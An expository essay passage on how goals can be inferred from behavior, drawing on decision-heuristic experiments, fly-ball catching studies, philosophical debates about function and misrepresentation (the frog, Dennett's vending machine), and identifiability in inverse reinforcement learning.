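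In 2006, Thorsten Pachur and Ralph Hertwig asked people which of two infectious diseases was more common in Germany. Many people have heard of leprosy and cholera, although hardly anyone there catches them. The disease participants recognized was the more common one only about 60 percent of the time, and they chose it about as often. In earlier experiments on city populations, people had chosen the city they recognized in around 90 percent of cases.

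Pachur and Hertwig argued that recognition comes to mind before any other knowledge. As they expected, people answered faster when they relied on recognition, and relied on it more often under time pressure. Direct knowledge of the outcome, such as knowing that a disease has almost died out, could lead people to set recognition aside. Hardwick and colleagues found a similar effect of time pressure on practiced key presses.

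When Gigerenzer and Goldstein pooled 43 studies and domains in 2011, they found that people chose the option they recognized more often where recognition was a better guide to the right answer, with a correlation of .57. One would expect this if people want the right answer, but the correlation compares different questions, and people may know more about some subjects than others. In a better-controlled experiment published in 2006, Rüdiger Pohl used the same Swiss cities for two questions, which city was larger and which was farther from the town of Interlaken. People chose the city they recognized much more often when the question was about size. The names and the feeling of recognition were the same for both questions, so that feeling alone does not trigger the choice.

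People don't always rely on recognition alone, even where it is a good guide. *Challenging some common beliefs* (Bröder and Newell, 2008) describes an experiment set up to favor the recognition heuristic as much as possible, in which other knowledge still influenced half of the participants.

### Keeping a strategy after the payoffs change

A person might use take-the-best where it works well and a more thorough method elsewhere. We would then look for a goal in how the person chooses between strategies, which psychologists call strategy selection. In *Adaptive flexibility and maladaptive routines in selecting fast and frugal decision strategies*, Bröder and Schiffer (2006) tested strategy selection by changing the payoffs halfway through an experiment.

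Participants repeatedly chose one of three companies' shares. Four cues described each company, and every piece of information they uncovered reduced their gain by 4 percent. Take-the-best earned the most in one environment, while the other favored a weighing rule, which multiplies each cue by its importance and adds up the results. After 80 choices, half of the participants moved to the environment they had not yet seen, and half of those received a hint that something had changed.

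In *The importance of learning when making inferences*, Rieskamp (2008) reanalyzed the data by classifying each participant as using one of the two strategies.

| Better-paying strategy, first half | Better-paying strategy, second half | Participants using the better one in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | Take-the-best | 77% |
| Weighing | Weighing | 70% |
| Weighing | Take-the-best | 65% |
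| Take-the-best | Weighing | 27% |

The bottom row shows the clearest case of people keeping an old strategy. In the first half, 58 percent of participants who met the same environment without earlier practice used the weighing rule. Many people could therefore find the better strategy there, but practice with take-the-best made them less likely to find it.

The third row is less clear, because Bröder and Schiffer found no switch to take-the-best in that group in their own analysis. They included three more strategies that combine several cues, and so classified more people as combining cues. The same choices can therefore look like flexibility or routine depending on which strategies an analyst considers. Bröder and Newell suggest that people may gather evidence until it passes a threshold, rather than choose between separate strategies. A lower threshold produces behavior much like take-the-best.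 On that account, the participants who stayed with their strategy had failed to adjust a threshold.

According to Bröder and Newell, neither the hint nor a switch to a similar task helped much. They contrast this with people's success in new tasks, where the share using take-the-best rose with its relative payoff (a correlation of .83 across 11 conditions). They conclude that people may select strategies differently in a new task than in one that has become routine.

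Rieskamp thinks that one learning process can explain both. In his model, each strategy *i* has an expectancy *q*(*i*), and a person selects it with probability

$$p(i)=\frac{q(i)}{\sum_j q(j)}.$$

Each payoff is added to the expectancy of the strategy that produced it. Suppose a participant's expectancy after the first half is 900 for take-the-best and 100 for weighing, and from then on take-the-best earns nothing while weighing earns 25 each time. Weighing needs 32 successes to catch up, but at first she tries it only once in ten choices. On average she needs about 115 choices to reach equal expectancies, but the second half of the experiment had only 80.

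This learner is model-free and its "actions" are whole strategies, so it has no model of the market to update when it gets a hint that the market has changed. The participants were somewhat more flexible. In Rieskamp's simulation, weighing became the more likely strategy only roughly 100 choices after the point where the experiment ended, which he judged too slow compared with what people did.

These results are only weak evidence that the participants weren't trying to earn money. All three shares could produce similar payoffs, so a poor strategy was hard to notice, and participants were told that something had changed but not how to respond. A more troubling result comes from a 2003 experiment by Ben Newell, Nicola Weston and David Shanks, in which people could have worked out the costs in advance. A correct choice earned 7 pence, and each of six cues cost 1 penny. Someone who bought all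 six could earn at most 1 penny, while someone who guessed without buying any would earn 3.5 pence on average. Yet according to Rieskamp's reanalysis, the weighing rule described people's early choices best, and take-the-best overtook it only with experience. In a second experiment, 38 percent of participants kept paying for a useless cue. People do move toward the outcome, but often by trial and error rather than by calculating what the new conditions require.

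### Catching a ball whose flight changes

A baseball outfielder can use the *gaze heuristic* to catch a ball that is already high and falling. The player looks at the ball, starts running, and adjusts speed so that the angle of gaze stays constant. In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman described a related rule that covers the whole flight.

Suppose a fielder stands exactly where the ball will land. If the ball travels horizontally at speed *u* and is in the air for a time *T*, then ignoring air resistance, its height at time *t* is *gt*(*T* − *t*)/2, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, and its horizontal distance from her is *u*(*T* − *t*). The tangent of her angle of gaze is the ratio of the two:

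$$\tan\gamma=\frac{g\,t\,(T-t)/2}{u\,(T-t)}=\frac{g}{2u}\,t.$$

The tangent therefore grows at a constant rate, about 0.49 every second for a ball that travels at 10 meters a second. If the growth slows, the ball will land in front of her and she should run forward. If it speeds up, the ball will fly over her and she should run back. A fielder who runs so that the rate stays constant reaches the ball without estimating where it will land.

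On ordinary fly balls, a fielder who predicts the landing point and runs there takes a path similar to that of one who follows a visual heuristic. *Catching fly balls in virtual reality* (Fink, Foo and Warren, 2009) tested three explanations by altering the ball's vertical motion in mid-flight: fielders predict the ball's path from a mental model, run so as to cancel the ball's apparent vertical acceleration, or run so that the ball appears to trace a straight line. The participants, all experienced players according to the Los Angeles Times (2010), wore headsets and ran freely in a room 40 feet square. Their movements fitted the acceleration-canceling explanation.

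McLeod, Reed and colleagues (2008), in *How soccer players head the ball*, switched a virtual ball from its usual curved path to a straight one. About one reaction time later, the players changed speed, which brought their angle of gaze back toward its earlier pattern of growth.

Both experiments distinguish between ways of reaching the ball. They don't test whether players want to reach it, which all the accounts assume. A player who follows the heuristic copes better with the change than one who predicts the landing spot only once, at the start, and so runs to the wrong place. Using a heuristic is therefore compatible with having a goal here, because following a rule with constant feedback can be a flexible way to pursue an outcome, provided the feedback stays tied to that outcome.

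The result about mechanism is also less certain than it first appeared. A player might instead predict the landing point and keep updating the prediction. Aguado and López-Moliner (2025) built such a model in *The predictive outfielder* and report that under normal gravity, as in Fink's experiment, its predictions are nearly indistinguishable from those of the optical rule. They therefore made gravity 10 percent stronger or weaker in virtual reality. The optical rule does not use gravity, while their model needs an estimate of it to calculate the remaining flight time.

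The predictive model matched how players' paths changed with gravity, but the optical rule did not, even after the researchers gave the rule extra adjustable parameters. The model fit best with players' estimate of gravity set to a weighted average, 19 percent Earth's normal value and 81 percent the simulated one. Under the stronger gravity, a player with this estimate would overestimate the time left by about 1.8 percent, or some 60 milliseconds of a 3.5-second flight. However, the experiment had data from only 11 people, and the ball vanished for the last tenth of its flight, which may have encouraged players to predict.

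Even without a headset, the optical rule works poorly on some fly balls. Michael McBeath and colleagues showed in 2008 that a high pop-up with strong spin can loop or double back near its peak, and that fielders following the rule then waver between running in and running out. Wang, McBeath and Sugar (2015) report that fielders keep to the rule even on these balls. This resembles a small-scale evolutionary trap, although fielders can often recover before the ball comes down.

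A fielder's decision whether to run for a fly ball seems to depend on something other than the optical rule. Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, found that the rule does not explain how people judge whether they can catch a ball. The rule can steer a fielder toward a ball she cannot reach. Giving up on such a ball requires some estimate of the outcome, so giving up is better evidence of a goal than running is.

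### When a shortcut is a way of pursuing a goal

The rules for catching suggest a different way to think about heuristics. *Resource-rational analysis*, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in a 2020 article, assumes that people pursue their goals as well as they can with limited time, knowledge and computing power. The best strategy *h* in environment *E* is then the one that maximizes

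$$\mathbb{E}[\,u \mid h, E\,]-C(h),$$

where *u* is the value of the result and *C*(*h*) is the cost of using the strategy. A shortcut that sometimes gives the wrong answer can be the best choice if a better one would take too much effort.

*Computational elements of natural vision*, a review of research on how people use their eyes, describes a model that applies similar reasoning to catching. Boris Belousov and colleagues developed the model in 2016. It treats the fielder as a controller that makes the best use of noisy and delayed information. They found that behavior resembling the optical rules emerged in some conditions and prediction in others, so a single goal may produce both of these seemingly competing strategies.

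If a person's heuristic is a bounded approximation to a goal, her errors should shrink when she has more time or when errors are penalized more. She should also change strategy when penalties or payoffs change. In 2018, Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues tested the first prediction on anchoring, the tendency of numerical estimates to stay too close to an initial guess. They varied the penalties for errors and for time separately. As predicted, people adjusted further from the initial guess when the penalty for errors was higher, and less far when the penalty for time was higher.

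Higher stakes don't always reduce errors. Benjamin Enke, Uri Gneezy and colleagues (2023) gave 1,236 students in Nairobi several problems that commonly mislead people, including one on anchoring. Students offered rewards worth more than a month's income took about 40 percent longer to answer, but their answers improved only slightly or not at all. The extra time suggests that they cared a good deal about being right but did not know a better method. An experimenter who measured only accuracy, which depends on ability as well as effort, might conclude that they didn't care.

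The theorist must fix the penalty for each strategy in one environment and then use those penalties to predict behavior in the next. Otherwise the theory can explain any behavior, because the theorist can assign a low penalty to whatever strategy a person used and a high penalty to every other, which makes her behavior optimal. A utility function that gives 1 to each action the policy takes makes any policy optimal in the same way.

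Suppose a quick method gives the right answer 70 percent of the time and a slow method 85 percent. If the prize for a right answer is *S* dollars, the slow method earns 0.15*S* more on average. If a person uses the quick method when the prize is $1 and the slow one when it is $4, the extra effort must cost her the equivalent of 15 to 60 cents. Now the experimenter changes the problems so that the slow method is only 2 percentage points better. At a prize of $4 it earns an extra 8 cents, so the theory predicts that she will go back to the quick method. If she stays with the slow one, the theorist needs independent evidence, such as shorter response times, to conclude that thinking now takes her less effort.

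The experiments on shares come close to this standard. In earlier studies, people bought less information when its price rose, but they may have simply disliked paying, without weighing what the information was worth. Arndt Bröder and his colleagues therefore kept the price the same across conditions and varied only how much people earned from extra accuracy. The correlation of .83 comes from those conditions, so a dislike of paying cannot explain it. Still, a sizable minority in every condition used the less profitable strategy.

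The participants who kept using take-the-best after the payoffs changed are harder to explain with the theory. A theorist could add the assumption that switching strategies takes a one-time effort. People should then switch more readily when they expect many more choices, because the same effort would benefit more of those choices. If they are just as slow to switch with 500 choices ahead of them as with 80, the explanation fails.

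### Playing an unfamiliar game

In a board game, researchers can change the goal and tell people so directly. Zhang, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *People use fast, goal-directed simulation to reason about novel games*, designed 121 variants of tic-tac-toe. Some changed the board size, others let one player open with two pieces or allowed only diagonal rows to win, and in ten, a player who completed a row lost. These ten apply the reversal in Shah's example to people. The researchers asked 484 participants to judge how fair or how enjoyable the games would be before playing any of them.

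In *People use fast, flat goal-directed simulation to reason about novel problems*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the work to over 1,000 participants, some of whom played the games for the first time or predicted other players' moves. They compared people with the Intuitive Gamer, a model that looks only one move ahead. It scores a move by how much it advances the player's own goal, how much it blocks the opponent's, and how close it is to the center of the board. It then chooses a move at random, with higher-scoring moves more likely.

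In the 2024 version, if four in a row wins, extending one's own row to three adds 2³ = 8 points to a move's score, and stopping the opponent from making three adds 2<sup>2.5</sup>, or about 5.7. Completing the winning row adds 32, and blocking the opponent's winning row adds 16. To judge a whole game, the model simulates a small number of games against itself, 20 in the 2024 version.

This is close to the heuristic many children use in ordinary tic-tac-toe, except that the model works out from the rules what counts as progress. Like the minimax player, it takes the goal as an input, but it searches very little. Collins and colleagues report that it predicted people's judgments and moves significantly better than models that search more deeply. It also ran about 700 times faster than their model of an expert, and its evaluations of the games still matched optimal play far better than a random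 player's did. They present it as a resource-rational way to approach a new problem.

The finding is good evidence that people can redirect a simple heuristic toward a new goal before they have any experience of what works. In the experiments on shares, people had to discover from their earnings that conditions had changed, and many were slow to do so. The instructions may explain part of the difference, since players who are given a written rule don't have to detect a change. The games were also more familiar than their number suggests, because they all involved placing pieces on a grid and watching for rows, which most adults have done since childhood. The ten games in which a row loses are the hardest to explain by old habits, but they are only 8 percent of the set, so a model could fit people's play well across all 121 games and still describe it badly in those ten.

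## Deciding which outcome is being pursued

The researchers who studied unfamiliar board games told their participants what counted as winning, so they knew what the participants were trying to do. An experimenter can't give a frog instructions, and so has to choose a description of the outcome the frog might be pursuing. The same behavior can count as success under one description and failure under another.

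### The frog and the pellet

A frog catches passing flies with its tongue. If someone tosses a small lead pellet past it, the frog will catch and swallow that too. Jerome Lettvin and his colleagues, who studied the signals a frog's eye sends to its brain, noted in 1959 that a frog will starve surrounded by food that doesn't move.

| Proposed goal | Live fly | Moving lead pellet | Motionless fly |
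|---|---|---|---|
| Catch food | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Catch small, dark, moving things | Succeeds | Succeeds | Nothing to catch |
| Catch whatever it snaps at | Succeeds | Succeeds | Nothing to catch |

Whether a tank full of flying pellets is a new environment for the frog also depends on how we describe it. It is new if we sort environments by what is edible in them, but much like the pond if we sort them by the patterns that reach the frog's eye. The same problem arises for a video game character that always runs to a wall on the right, since its goal could be "move right" or "reach the wall."

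Further tests narrow the options, but they can't identify the frog's target on their own. Suppose we classify objects by whether they are edible, whether they are small and dark, and whether they move. That gives eight kinds of object, and if the frog's target could be any collection of kinds, there are 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 possible targets. If the frog never makes mistakes, each kind we show it eliminates half of the remaining targets, and after all eight only one is left. That target is just the list of kinds the frog snaps at, including pellets. If the frog can make mistakes, a snap at a pellet no longer proves that pellets belong to the target, and the experimenter has to decide which snaps are mistakes. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*, because anyone can turn an apparent mistake into a success by adding "or a pellet" to the description of the target.

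Philosophers have mostly discussed this as a question about what the signal from the frog's eye represents. Ruth Millikan looks at what the signal did for the frog's ancestors. It helped them survive when it led them to snap at food, so she concludes that it represents food and that snapping at a pellet is a mistake. Karen Neander, who works with the similar case of the toad, asks what the visual system has the function of responding to. Her answer is small, dark, moving objects of a certain kind. On her view, the visual system works properly when it responds to a pellet, even though the animal gets nothing to eat. Both philosophers think natural selection determines what the signal represents, but they reach different answers.

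Jerry Fodor tried to explain mistakes without appealing to selection. He proposed that mistakes depend on correct responses, but not the reverse. A person who mistakes a cow for a horse says "horse" only because she already connects that word with horses, but she would call horses "horse" even if no cow had ever fooled her. This proposal seems to favor Neander's answer about the frog. If all flies turned white, the frog could still snap at other small, dark, moving things, but if it stopped responding to such things, it would miss the flies too.

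To avoid reading more into a signal than the facts support, Fred Dretske argued that an internal state acquires a definite meaning while an animal learns from experience what to respond to. Fodor objected that learning has no clear end. If the frog meets its first pellet while it is still learning, the pellet helps to fix the meaning, and the response is a mistake only if learning has already ended. Dretske's account also gives no definite meaning to inborn responses. He accepted this and concluded that there are no inborn beliefs.

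Some of this disagreement comes from asking different questions. Someone predicting the frog's next snap should use "small, dark, moving things," while someone explaining why frogs snap at all has to mention food. Neither description is enough to show that the frog has a goal in the sense used here. A frog that keeps snapping at a fly behind a pane of glass is only responding to small, dark, moving things, whereas a frog that goes around the glass is pursuing them. The barrier between the robot vacuum cleaner and its lamp had the same purpose as the glass.

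### A vending machine in Panama

Dennett thinks that some questions about purpose have no answer beyond the best available interpretation. His example, from the 1980s, is a soft-drink machine built to accept US quarters. When someone inserts a coin of the right weight, thickness, diameter and material, the machine enters a certain internal state and accepts the coin. In the United States, that state counts as detecting a quarter, and it is an error when a metal slug produces it.

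Between 1966 and 1984, American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas from the same stock as US quarters, and a standard vending machine can't tell the two coins apart. Suppose a Panamanian drinks company picks the machine to collect quarter-balboas. Nothing inside the machine has changed, but the state that counted as detecting a US quarter now counts as detecting a quarter-balboa, and a US quarter is now a kind of slug. Dennett says that if the machine had reached Panama by accident, its first acceptance of a quarter-balboa would have meant nothing, though it could acquire the new purpose as soon as someone decided to use it to collect those coins.

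Many philosophers would accept all this about a machine, because its purposes come from the people who use it. Fodor, Dretske and John Searle deny that the same is true of people, because they think our thoughts have a meaning that doesn't depend on how anyone interprets them. Dennett replies with a second story, in which a woman who wants to see the 25th century hibernates inside a robot she has designed to keep her alive until 2401. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger, make plans and bargain with other robots, and it may end up with projects of its own that harm her. Dennett argues that if the robot's purposes are still only borrowed from its designer, then ours are borrowed too, because natural selection shaped us as vehicles for preserving our genes. Natural selection involved no intentions or instructions that could settle a dispute about what a trait is for. In his view, when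 two interpretations are equally well supported, no further fact determines which is right.

An opponent can resist the comparison, since the robot's designer had real purposes to pass on and natural selection had none. Dennett knows this is awkward, but he thinks the chain of derived purposes has to start somewhere, and that a mindless process is the right place. His conclusion applies only when two descriptions fit equally well, and most pairs don't. "Accepts quarters" and "accepts quarter-balboas" fit equally well in Panama only because the coins are physically alike.

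In Dennett's example, the move to Panama changes the machine's purpose without changing anything it does, so watching the machine could not reveal the change. The machine doesn't pursue either purpose. If Panama introduced a heavier coin, the machine would reject it and do nothing to collect money in another way. A system can also pursue something its maker never wanted. Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener pointed out in 1950 that a weapon could be organized to seek out innocent victims, contrary to its designer's intentions. Dennett recommends judging what a thing is for by what it does well. For example, someone who sets out to make a pocket watch may produce one that is useless as a watch but excellent as a paperweight.

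### Why richer systems fit fewer descriptions

Dennett's simple thermostat has the same problem as the vending machine. If it is connected to a water tank or a train, it will regulate the water level or the speed, and nothing in its mechanism makes "keep the room warm" a better description than "keep this quantity near that value."

Dennett then imagines giving the thermostat an eye that can recognize huddled, shivering people and an ear so that they can tell it how cold they are. He adds some geography, so that it can conclude it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. He also gives it more tasks, such as choosing a fuel, buying it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checking the weather stripping. The goal "keep the water level steady" can't explain why the device looks for shivering people or checks the weather stripping. With enough additions, Dennett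 says, only one interpretation remains in practice, though others are always possible in principle. He credits the computer scientist John McCarthy with a comparison to code-breaking, in which a longer coded text is less likely to have two unrelated solutions.

The additions also change how the thermostat behaves in a new environment. If the elaborate thermostat were connected to a water tank, it would detect that there was no room and no one to keep warm. If it were moved to a house with a different climate and different fuel suppliers, it would change to an internal state that worked there. An experimenter can therefore test the system with more kinds of changes, because it has more senses to detect them and more ways to respond.

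Animals differ in the same way. Rats that became ill after eating one kind of pellet later pressed less for that kind, so "get small, hard things from the lever" poorly describes what they were doing. If a frog spat out its first few pellets and then ignored them while still catching flies, that would be a similar reason to describe its goal as "food" rather than "small, dark, moving things."

No test can show which of two outcomes a system is pursuing if the system has no way of telling them apart. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet exactly like Earth except that the liquid people there call water has a different chemical composition, which ordinary observers can't detect. A person secretly moved there would carry on as usual, and watching her drink would not reveal which liquid she was after. The Panamanian coins raise the same problem for a much simpler device.

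The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, suggests a stricter standard for attributing any goal to a system. A goal description is justified only if it unites behaviors that no single mechanism explains. A simple thermostat fails this standard because one mechanism explains everything it does. A ball in a bowl also fails, since gravity and the shape of the bowl account for every path it takes. For the frog, the answer depends on its nervous system. If one pathway from eye to tongue produces every catch, that pathway is enough to explain the behavior. If the frog also turns, creeps and jumps to reach its prey, and different mechanisms produce these movements, "it is after prey" captures something that a description of any one mechanism would miss. The standard is appealing, but applying it requires knowledge of the mechanisms, which behavior alone may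 not provide.

### What the system would have done

Nagel and others tried to define goals by plasticity and persistence, without mentioning minds or history. Their definitions have trouble with cases where the goal is not reached. If a cat crouches at a mousehole all afternoon and no mouse appears, its crouching is consistent with waiting for a mouse or for a bird. The obvious repair is to say that the cat is after a mouse if it would have chased and caught one had one appeared, adjusting its pursuit as needed. Tugby (2024) examines this repair in detail in *The property of goal-directedness*.

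Israel Scheffler had already pointed out in 1963 that the cat would also have gone for a bowl of cream, but that this doesn't mean it was crouching there to get cream. The same difficulty arises with the frog. It would catch a fly or a pellet if either appeared, so under the analysis it has both goals.

The analysis can also miss a goal that a system does have. Suppose the cat is waiting to catch a mouse, but the moment one appears, the cat's owner puts down some salmon and the cat loses interest in the mouse. It is then false that the cat would have caught the mouse. Requiring the cat's physical and psychological state to stay the same throughout the chase can deal with this case, but not with interference from outside. Tugby discusses a bird of prey that aims to kill but regularly only wounds, perhaps because its prey cast unusual shadows that disorient it. Everything the bird does, and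 everything it would do in those surroundings, fits the goal of wounding.

Adding the condition "provided that no obstacle interferes" doesn't help. A list of all possible obstacles would never end, and if an obstacle is anything that prevents the outcome, the analysis amounts to saying that the bird would kill its prey unless something stopped it, which is true of every bird and every stone. An experimenter avoids this problem because she doesn't need a definition that covers all obstacles. She can name one, such as the shadows, and remove it with even lighting. If the bird then kills its prey, "kill" is a better description of the outcome it pursues than "wound."

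Philosophers have had the same trouble defining ordinary dispositions such as fragility. Many now hold that dispositions are real properties that explain what a thing would do and are distinct from what it would do. Tugby proposes taking the same view of goals seriously. On that view, there can be a fact about whether the frog is after food, even if its behavior in every test also fits another description. The view does not help anyone discover that fact, however. It also has to distinguish goals from other dispositions, such as a ball's disposition to roll downhill.

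The ball is hard to exclude on behavior alone, because it reaches the bottom of smooth bowls of every size. Nagel excluded it by adding a condition he called orthogonality, which requires, roughly, that the system's response not follow from the disturbance by physical law alone. A ball pushed up the side has to roll back, whereas a frog could have been built so that its tongue always landed to the left of the fly. But the actual frog, built as it is, also obeys physical law. The contrast depends on comparing it with frogs built differently, and the same comparison can be made for the ball, since one with a weight hidden on one side would come to rest differently.

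Changing the bowl is a better test. If the new bowl has two hollows with a ridge between them, a ball that settles in the shallower one stays there. So it isn't pursuing the lowest point, because it doesn't find another way there when the direct one is blocked. The description "moves downhill from wherever it is" fits the ball in both bowls, just as "catches small, dark, moving things" fits the frog in the pond and in the tank of pellets.

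### Robust outcomes with a history

Nicholas Shea, a philosopher of cognitive science, combines facts about behavior with facts about the past. He calls an outcome a *robust outcome function* of a system if the system produces it in response to a range of inputs and in a range of relevant external conditions. For example, a squirrel raiding a bird feeder crawls along a thin branch, loses its balance in the wind, recovers, gets past a collar designed to keep squirrels out and reaches the nuts.

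Shea then asks whether producing the outcome in the past helps explain why the system produces it now. This can happen through natural selection, through learning from feedback, or because the outcome has helped the individual stay alive. The review *Representation in Cognitive Science by Nicholas Shea* illustrates the last of these with earthworms, whose burrowing makes the soil more suitable for them. Shea calls an outcome a *task function* if it is robust and has also been stabilized in one of these ways.

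His example is a mountain chickadee that can retrieve food it has hidden in different ways, starting from many places. Retrieving food has kept this bird alive, taught it to search again and helped its ancestors reproduce, so survival, learning and natural selection all support the same outcome. These processes can also support different outcomes, and any one of them is enough. A creature assembled by chance would have no task functions at first, however capable it was, but could acquire some by learning or by keeping itself alive.

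The ball passes the first half of this account if a starting position counts as an input, because it reaches the bottom from many positions and in many bowls. It fails the second half because its rolling down now isn't a result of what rolling down achieved before. Shea counts helping a thing persist as stabilization only for organisms, which have to keep maintaining themselves. Without that limit, a glass marble could pass the second half, because one that settles at the bottom of a bowl survives while one that bounces out breaks, so settling could be said to have helped it persist.

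As the review points out, an outcome that is both robust and stabilized is always a task function, but stabilization isn't required, because Shea also accepts deliberate design in its place. So if a carpenter puts a ball in a shallow dish to show which way a table slopes, the ball's movement to the lowest side still seems to be a task function, though an identical ball that fell into an identical dish by accident would have none. This distinction is reasonable if the question is what the ball is for, but it means that changing the environment can test only the robustness half of Shea's account.

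For the frog, the second half helps to explain why "food" seems a better answer. Catching small, dark, moving things kept its ancestors alive only when those things were edible. But selection also favored frogs that were good at catching such things, because that was how they got food, and food mattered because it led to nourishment and then to offspring. Okasha notes that when a behavior leads to one result and through it to another, choosing which result is "the" function is partly a matter of convention, and he thinks the same is probably true of "the" goal. The frog's evolutionary history rules out goals outside this chain, such as catching lead pellets as such, but leaves several possible goals within it.

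### What remains disputed

Dennett sees no point between the simplest thermostat and a human being at which real goals appear. Okasha thinks he may well be right that no sharp line separates real from merely apparent purposes, but adds that there can still be clear cases on both sides. Shea's first condition fits this view, because a system can succeed in a wide or narrow range of circumstances. One recent analysis of dispositions makes the idea more exact by requiring a thing to produce the outcome in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. The difficulty is deciding which cases are relevant. A frog that catches every small, dark, moving thing gets food 95 percent of the time in a pond where 95 percent of such things are edible, and 5 percent of the time in a tank where 5 percent are. The frog is equally skilled in both places, but its overall success rate at catching food depends on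 how many ponds and how many tanks we include.

That choice is one way an observer's interests may enter. Okasha considers a more radical possibility, that people project goals onto nature. From an early age, people tend to see purpose where there is none, and the processes that philosophers call goal-directed work by very different mechanisms. Knowing how a salamander regrows a limb does not help explain how a salmon finds its home stream. He thinks goals are most likely to be an objective feature of the world if the systems that have them share an internal feature, probably a representation of the end state that helps produce the behavior. Some AI researchers draw a related conclusion, that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively.

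Even an account that starts from objective facts may depend partly on the observer. In *Representation in Cognitive Science - Replies* (2019), Shea responds to Frances Egan's claim that the theory in his 2018 book contains a pragmatic element he had not recognized. Such an element could be harmless. With the frog, for example, we choose whether to ask what it will snap at next or what snapping did for its ancestors, but each question has an answer that doesn't depend on us. It would be more damaging if two people could ask the same question, have all the same evidence, give incompatible answers and both be right. Dennett accepts that this can happen in cases like the vending machine's, and Fodor and Searle deny that it can happen with human thought.

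Philosophers also lack an agreed rule for excluding descriptions that only restate what a system does. Requiring a description to predict untested cases rules out "catch whatever it snaps at" and a complete list of the kinds of object the frog has snapped at so far. It doesn't rule out "moves downhill from wherever it is," which predicts what a ball will do in a new bowl. Bennett would exclude that description because a single mechanism explains the ball's movements, and Shea would exclude it because those movements have no suitable history. These standards can give different results. If a single reflex produces all of a frog's catches, the frog has no goal by Bennett's standard, but catching food can still be one of its task functions by Shea's.

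## What choices across several environments reveal about a reward function

Computer scientists usually avoid the dispute over how to describe an outcome by fixing the possible descriptions in advance. They list the states an agent can be in and describe its goal as a reward function, which gives each state a number. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to work out those numbers from the agent's behavior. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a programmer chooses the rewards and the agent learns how to act.

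Researchers studied how to infer rewards from behavior before the problem was called inverse reinforcement learning. In 1964 the engineer Rudolf Kalman asked whether someone watching an optimal control system can recover the costs it minimizes, and economists have long inferred people's preferences from what they buy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, explain why a summary of past behavior is not enough to predict behavior when conditions change. They cite the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people change their decision rules when government policy changes. To predict how investors would respond to a new tax on trades, an economist needs to know what they want from trading as well as how they trade now.

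### Why one environment is not enough

Suppose there are *d* states. For each action *a*, the matrix *P<sub>a</sub>* has a row for every state, listing the probabilities of moving from there to each of the states. The matrix *P<sub>π</sub>* takes each row from whichever action the policy *π* chooses in that state. *R* is a column of *d* rewards, *I* is the identity matrix, and *γ* again discounts later rewards. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proved in 2000 that the policy is optimal exactly when, for every action *a*,

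$$(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\ \ge\ 0$$

in every row. The second and third factors together give the value of each state, since

$$(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R = R+\gamma P_\pi R+\gamma^2P_\pi^2R+\dots,$$

which adds up the reward there and all the discounted rewards that follow if the agent keeps to its policy. Multiplying these values by *P<sub>π</sub>* gives the average value of the next state if the agent follows the policy now. Multiplying them by *P<sub>a</sub>* gives the average if it takes action *a* once and then returns to the policy. The condition therefore means that no single departure from the policy pays.

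An observer who knows the environment and the policy can calculate everything in this formula except *R*. Each row is then a linear inequality in the rewards, and usually a whole region of reward functions satisfies them all. The region always includes the constant reward function, which gives every state the same number. All routes are then equally good, so the left side is zero and any policy is optimal. A constant reward is therefore consistent with any behavior and can't be used to predict what the system will do, like the utility function that awards 1 to whatever a policy does.

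More than one reward function usually fits an agent's behavior. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes an agent that takes the shortest path to a square *x* from anywhere in a grid. Perhaps only *x* is rewarding, or perhaps another square, *y*, has a smaller reward and the agent passes through it whenever that doesn't lengthen the trip.

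### Narrowing the rewards with more environments

Adding walls can help distinguish these two explanations. In one of Amin and Singh's mazes, the agent goes to *y* when *y* is at most 4 steps away and *x* is at least 11. Suppose each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.8, only these two squares are rewarding, and the agent stays at whichever one it chooses. Then choosing *y* at 4 steps over *x* at 11 means *y* is worth at least 0.8<sup>7</sup>, or about 21 percent, of what *x* is worth. If the agent chose *x* when *x* was 10 steps away and *y* was still 4, *y* could be worth at most 0.8<sup>6</sup>, or about 26 percent, of what *x* is worth.

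Each environment adds inequalities of this kind. A reward function fits the whole series of environments only if it satisfies all of them, so the set of reward functions that fit the series is the intersection of the sets that fit each environment. Adding an environment can shrink this set or leave it unchanged.

Observing an agent in more environments never removes all ambiguity about its rewards. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, or adding the same number to each, doesn't change which policy is best. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 therefore lead to the same behavior as 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. Amin and Singh regard this as a difference in notation and count an agent's rewards as known once everything else about them is fixed. Observation also can't rule out a constant reward function, since an indifferent agent could behave in any way, including exactly like an agent with preferences. This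 ambiguity is more than a matter of notation, so Amin and Singh require their method to be right only when the true rewards are not constant.

A better choice of environments can remove the remaining ambiguity. Suppose a mouse can end up with an empty dish, grain or cheese. The experimenter has already offered these in pairs and found that the mouse prefers cheese to grain and grain to an empty dish. Since the scale and starting point are arbitrary, she can set the empty dish at 0 and cheese at 1. The value of grain, *x*, then lies between them. In a cage with all three dishes open, the mouse goes to the cheese whether *x* is 0.1 or 0.9.

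She now lets the mouse either stay with the grain or go through a door. Behind the door it gets cheese with probability *p* and the empty dish otherwise. Going through the door is worth *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*, so staying shows that *x* is at least *p*, and leaving shows that it is at most *p*. If she always sets *p* at the midpoint of the range still possible for *x*, each environment halves that range. For a mouse that values grain at 0.3, the first four environments are as follows.

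| Chance of cheese behind the door | Mouse's choice | Remaining range for *x* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Door | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.25 | Grain | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 0.375 | Door | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 0.3125 | Door | 0.25 to 0.3125 |

Ten environments reduce the range to 1/1024, or about 0.001. The mouse has to know the odds in each environment, or its choices will reflect its guesses about the door as well as how much it values grain.

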